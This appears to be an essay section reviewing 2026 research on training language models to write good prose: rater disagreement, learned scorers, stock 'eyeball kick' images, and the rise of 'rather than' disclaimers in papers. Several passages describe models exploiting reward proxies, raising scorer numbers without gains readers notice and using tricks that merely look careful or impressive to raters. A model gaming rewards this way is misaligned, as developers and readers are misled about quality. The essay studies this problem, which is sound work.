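A company that wants its model to write good prose depends on readers' taste at every step, from defining good prose to the final test. Nobody can tell it whether a short story is right, the way a lawyer can tell the company with the tenants whether an answer is right.

### What gets graded, and by whom

Developers mostly begin with the parts of writing that a request can specify. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorts these requirements into content, style, format and length. Both this paper and *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) test their models on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests in fields from law to literature. A language model with 7 billion parameters grades each answer against criteria specific to the request. If someone asks for a 500-word ghost story that is told by a lighthouse keeper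 and ends with a question, a judge can check the length, the narrator and the last sentence with some confidence. But a story can meet all three requirements and still bore its readers.

People agree much less about the rest of the quality. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, paid five native English speakers with experience of writing or editing to rate comments on stories. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied a habit of style in scientific papers, and two of them marked which uses of it annoyed them. The agreement figures below would all be 1 if agreement were perfect:

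| Study | Judges | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Three annotators with computing backgrounds | Which answers meet more of the requirements? | 0.96 |
| Stahl and colleagues | Three language models | Which of two comments is more constructive? | 0.46 |
| Stahl and colleagues | Five people who write or edit | How good is this comment, from 1 to 5? | 0.31 |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | Two researchers who review papers | Does this phrase annoy you? | 0.18 |

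These are different statistics, so only the large differences mean much. The figure of 0.96 also compares the annotators' rankings with the order the researchers intended, while the others compare judges with one another. Still, people seem to find it far easier to agree that a story ends with a question than that a phrase is irritating. The language models agreed with each other somewhat more than the writers and editors did, but that could just mean the models share preferences. None of these studies gave the same texts to lay readers and professional writers, so we can't tell from them whether professional experience makes people agree more.

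### Scorers that learn part of a judgement

Stahl and colleagues trained models to comment on stories rather than write them, but the procedure is the same. They divided constructive feedback into three dimensions: priority (the comment addresses the story's biggest problem), specificity (it fits only that story), and actionability (following it would improve the story). They trained a small scorer for each dimension on 1,920 comments that people had rated, and used the average of the three scores as the reward.

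The scorers' combined reward correlated at 0.43 with the five raters' verdicts on overall constructiveness. Three much larger language models, prompted to judge by majority vote, reached 0.38. Squaring these figures shows that the scorers explain 18 per cent of the variation in the verdicts and the larger models 14 per cent. Disagreement between the raters accounts for some of the rest. By the usual formulas, a perfect scorer would reach only about 0.56 against a single rater's scores, or 0.83 against the average of all five. The trained scorers have only a small advantage in correlation, but they also take much less computing power to run.

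Training against the scorers raised all three scores. The table averages the scorers' results over three collections of stories, for one of the models, and compares them with the human ratings of a sample from the same collections:

| Dimension | Scorer, before and after (0 to 1) | People, before and after (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0.67 → 0.87 | 4.23 → 4.24 |
| Specificity | 0.96 → 0.99 | 4.81 → 4.85 |
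| Actionability | 0.76 → 0.86 | 3.70 → 3.96 |

The raters saw the improvement in actionability but almost none in priority, where the scorer measured the largest gain. The priority rating of 4.23 out of 5 still left room for improvement. When the researchers trained another copy on actionability alone, people rated its priority at 4.45 and its overall constructiveness at 4.01, compared with 3.69 for the copy trained on all three.

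The priority scorer had the weakest correlation with people's ratings of the quality it measured (0.35, against 0.42 for actionability and 0.53 for specificity), so a third of the reward probably went to something readers hardly noticed. A copy trained on priority alone got the highest scores for priority, yet the language-model judges ranked it last of eight versions on two of the three collections, so a developer who looked only at the scorers would have kept the wrong version.

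### Images that impress once

The complaints about fiction by language models are about what happens when a policy learns what its readers like at first sight. The blogger nostalgebraist wrote a post, "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", about stories by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He borrowed the poet Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy image that grabs the reader's attention. Scott Alexander discusses the post in Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*. In one example, a woman's shadow comes loose from her feet and she finds it under the kitchen table, "coiled" like a snake of smoke.

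Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, list habits that recur across several models. The models reuse some 20 or 30 stock images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats. They combine the abstract with the physical, as when a jar of a boy's laughter breaks and the laughter pools on the floor. They also often use the pattern "not this, but that". According to Coagulopath, asking for another story hardly helps, because the model rearranges the same material.

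Alexander's explanation is that a model with limited ability, under strong pressure to please raters who have little training, learns a few easy tricks that work on them. He compares this with school essays in Kenya, where pupils had forty minutes to impress an examiner and memorised lists of "wow words". He defines bad taste in the same way, as whatever is easy to make and impresses an undemanding audience until more experienced people tire of it. He thinks some of the images make sense and become grating only when one turns up every three sentences.

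This is criticism, not an experiment. The critics chose their examples, nobody counted how often the images occur, and Alexander is guessing when he says that raters' preferences shaped both of the models he quotes. But if his account is right, people who read one such story should like it more than people who read twenty, and someone could test that. The difference would matter for training because raters usually see one or two texts at a time, as the judges did in the creative-writing study where many stories shared an opening line.

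### Counting a habit of style

Zamaraeva and colleagues measured a plainer habit, that of describing something by contrast with what it isn't. They searched 4,744 papers on natural language processing (NLP) from 2019, before researchers commonly wrote with language models, and 1,821 from the first nine months of 2026. The figures are uses per 1,000 words:

| Construction | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
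| "X rather than Y" | 0.134 | 0.993 |
| "X, not Y" | 0.049 | 0.201 |
| "not X but Y" | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| "not only X but Y" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "instead of" | 0.165 | 0.105 |

The use of "rather than" increased sevenfold. The pattern "not X but Y", which readers often complain about, increased only slightly. The search for "X, not Y" also matched many unrelated phrases in the older papers, and allowing for these makes that pattern's increase about tenfold.

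To see how language models write on their own, the researchers had several of them write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. In a set of 200 real papers from 2019, "rather than" appeared 0.11 times per 1,000 words. It appeared 0.08 times in the versions by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 1.98 times in those by the much newer GPT-6-sol. Three recent Claude models also used it far more often than the 2019 papers. The researchers drafted much of their own paper with Claude and removed ten uses of "rather than" by hand.

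A phrase can be common without being a fault, so two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses by whether each one annoyed them, without knowing which papers the uses came from. One was annoyed by 11.5 per cent of the ordinary 2026 uses and 1.6 per cent of the 2019 uses. The other was annoyed by 8.3 per cent of the ordinary 2026 uses and none from 2019. But they were rarely annoyed by the same ones. Of the 652 uses from 2026 in the sample, 116 annoyed at least one of them and only 13 annoyed both. Both had expected the newer papers to annoy them more, which may have made them more alert to the phrase, although they didn't know which uses were new.

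The annoyance accumulates over a paper. If each use has a probability p of annoying a reader, and the uses are independent, then

probability that a paper with k uses annoys the reader at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 11.5 per cent, a paper with six uses, the median for 2026, has a 52 per cent chance of containing at least one annoying use. Allowing for the varying number of uses per paper, the researchers estimate that 51 per cent of the 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy one of them, and 42 per cent contain a use that would annoy the other. For the 2019 papers, the estimate is about 1 per cent or less. A rater who judged one sentence at a time would have approved about nine in ten of the 2026 uses, even though about half the papers contained at least one that annoyed them.

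In the uses that annoyed them, the writer tended to praise the chosen alternative and disparage the rejected one, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". Often no competent researcher would have defended the rejected alternative. In another irritating type, the writer denies making a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a later sample, 52 per cent of these disclaimers annoyed one annotator and 21 per cent annoyed the other, compared with 9 and 5 per cent of other uses. According to the two language models that classified the sampled uses, none of those from 2019 were of this type, compared with 28 per cent of those in GPT-5.6-sol's papers.

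### Whether preference training caused it

The researchers suspect that preference training is responsible, and several of their results point that way. They examined four public datasets of the kind developers use to train models on preferences, and estimated how the presence of "rather than" affected which of two answers won. Converting their odds into probabilities for two answers of equal length that otherwise have an even chance gives:

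| Dataset | Who chose | Chance that the answer with "rather than" wins |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People | 58% |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 55% |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 52% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 50% |

People favoured the construction more than the language models did, so replacing the models with human raters would not have removed it. The preference is slight, but reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into a habit, as it apparently did with goblins. The comparison controlled only for length, so people and models may have favoured answers with the construction partly because those answers were better in other ways.

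A test on single sentences avoids part of that problem. The researchers took 424 sentences from real papers and replaced each "rather than" clause with an equally long clause that made no contrast. Four open reward models scored the original higher in 67 to 71 per cent of cases. For three of them, the score gap was also larger for clauses that had annoyed one of the annotators than for clauses that annotator had accepted. The other annotator's judgements showed no clear difference. All four models come from one family. Each sentence also had only one replacement, so the models may have been rewarding what the clause said and not the contrast.

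Instructions to be honest also had a small effect. In UltraFeedback, the language model writing each answer was given a randomly chosen principle to follow. Models told to be honest had 15 per cent higher odds of using "rather than" than models told to be helpful. Naming a bolder claim and disowning it is an easy way to look careful, so a developer who rewards the appearance of honesty may get more of these disclaimers. This prediction about training is a conjecture, because the experiment changed only the instructions.

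The most direct test doesn't support the theory. Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. For the recent papers, its rate of "rather than" was 0.44 per 1,000 words before preference training and 0.22 after it. For the 2019 papers, the rate went from 0.04 to 0.09 and then back to 0.04 in the final model. These figures are rough because the copies wrote short papers and seldom used the phrase, but they show no sign that preference training introduced the habit. GPT-4o didn't have the habit either. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that the cause may be the particular preference data used to train newer commercial models, which outsiders can't inspect. They call their evidence indirect.

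Their proposed mechanism would also explain Alexander's examples. In a comparison, a reader gives credit for a disclaimer or a striking image within one answer. Once training has made it common, both answers are likely to contain it, so a reader who is sick of it can't show that by choosing between them.

Banning "rather than" may not help much. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers on the 2019 topics, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. This resembles the substitution that followed length penalties, although the model seldom replaced one form with the other in the same sentence.

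### Two remedies

Ren and colleagues tried to make the reward model measure more exactly how well a piece of writing meets the user's request. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer a writing request, then answer it again with some of the requirements removed. For the ghost story, the second request might leave out the lighthouse keeper. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to train the reward model to score the answer to the full request higher, then used its scores as the reward for training several writing models.

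This method needs no human choices between answers. It also prevents the reward model from succeeding by recognising a favourite author's style, because the same model writes both answers. But for the same reason, the data hardly distinguish good prose from bad. If R1 fills both ghost stories with whispers and echoes, the pair gives the reward model no signal to penalise them.

Zhao and colleagues instead create a rubric for each request. A language model proposes 15 to 20 dimensions that matter for that piece of writing, merges them into 5 to 8, and describes each level of success on each dimension. The model being trained receives the rubric along with the request, both in training and in use. It first learns to imitate the best of five answers from a larger model, and is then trained by reinforcement learning with that larger model as the judge.

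The steps seem to matter. With a rubric that the larger model had written in one go, the smaller of the two trained writers scored 76.6 out of 100 on WritingBench, compared with 86.3 for the version with separate steps. The results for both remedies, converted to the same scale, are:

| Method and starting model | Graded by a language model | Graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| Removed requirements, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 → 64.4 | – |
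| Removed requirements, Qwen3-8B | 74.9 → 76.2 | – |
| Rubric for each request, Qwen3-4B | 68.1 → 86.3 | 54.6 → 70.8 |
| Rubric for each request, Qwen3-8B | 71.3 → 87.1 | 59.2 → 74.1 |

Ren and colleagues had people rank answers to test the reward model, but they used benchmarks to measure the gains in the trained models' prose. The benchmark scores are evidence that the trained models follow requests better, at least as graded by another model. Zhao and colleagues had four experts grade the answers without knowing their source. The experts gave lower marks than the grading model throughout but found nearly the same improvement, so the gain isn't just a quirk of that model.

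The experts' confirmation calls for caution for two reasons. They used the same criteria as the language models, so they judged whether each text met a list of requirements. The medical policy described earlier met more criteria but gave worse answers, and the same could happen with prose. The trained models also had a rubric that the starting models lacked. An untrained model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, scored 79.6 on its own and 86.4 after revising its answers with such criteria, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions. Finding out whether the prose is better would require giving the trained and starting models the same instructions and asking experienced readers which texts they would rather keep reading.

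### Whether a score can express taste

An optimist would say these faults lie in the data and the judges. Alexander's explanation supports this, since stronger models and more demanding raters would remove two of the causes he names. Stahl and colleagues' results also leave plenty of room for a better scorer. An optimist can add that a score needn't hold all writing to one standard. A rubric for a ghost story can differ from one for a grant application, and Zhao and colleagues intend theirs to allow different structures and styles.

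The opposing view is that a score built to please many readers leaves out what makes writing good to any one of them. Nguyen objected to measuring art by hours of engagement on similar grounds. Suppose three readers each give four stories a score out of ten. Three of the stories are unusual, and each gets 9 from a different reader and 4 from the other two. The fourth is safe and gets 6 from everyone. The unusual stories average 5.7, so a model trained on the average learns to write the safe one, even though each reader gave an unusual story a 9. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that scorers fitted to their annotators' consensus could similarly suppress dialects and unconventional styles.

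The argument is strong against pooling readers' judgements but weaker against scoring itself, because the company could fit a separate scorer to each reader. It also applies more to judging excellence than to finding faults. The two annotators in the study of NLP papers seldom objected to the same phrase, but both objected far more often to the 2026 papers than to the 2019 ones. Pooled judgements may therefore be good enough to detect a tiresome habit, if people read enough text to notice it, but a poor guide to which of two accomplished stories is better.

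A company could test the two views by asking twenty experienced editors to compare several hundred stories each, then training one policy on all their choices and a separate policy on each editor's own. Every editor would then read thirty new stories from the shared policy and thirty from their personal one, without knowing which was which. If the editors liked the shared policy's stories as much as their personal policy's, and agreed with each other more than the raters in these studies did, better data and judges would look sufficient. If each editor clearly preferred the personal policy, the pooled score would be losing something that more data of the same kind could not restore. The editors might also enjoy the first few stories from either policy but tire of them by the thirtieth, in which case the company would need judges who read stories in batches, whichever view is right.
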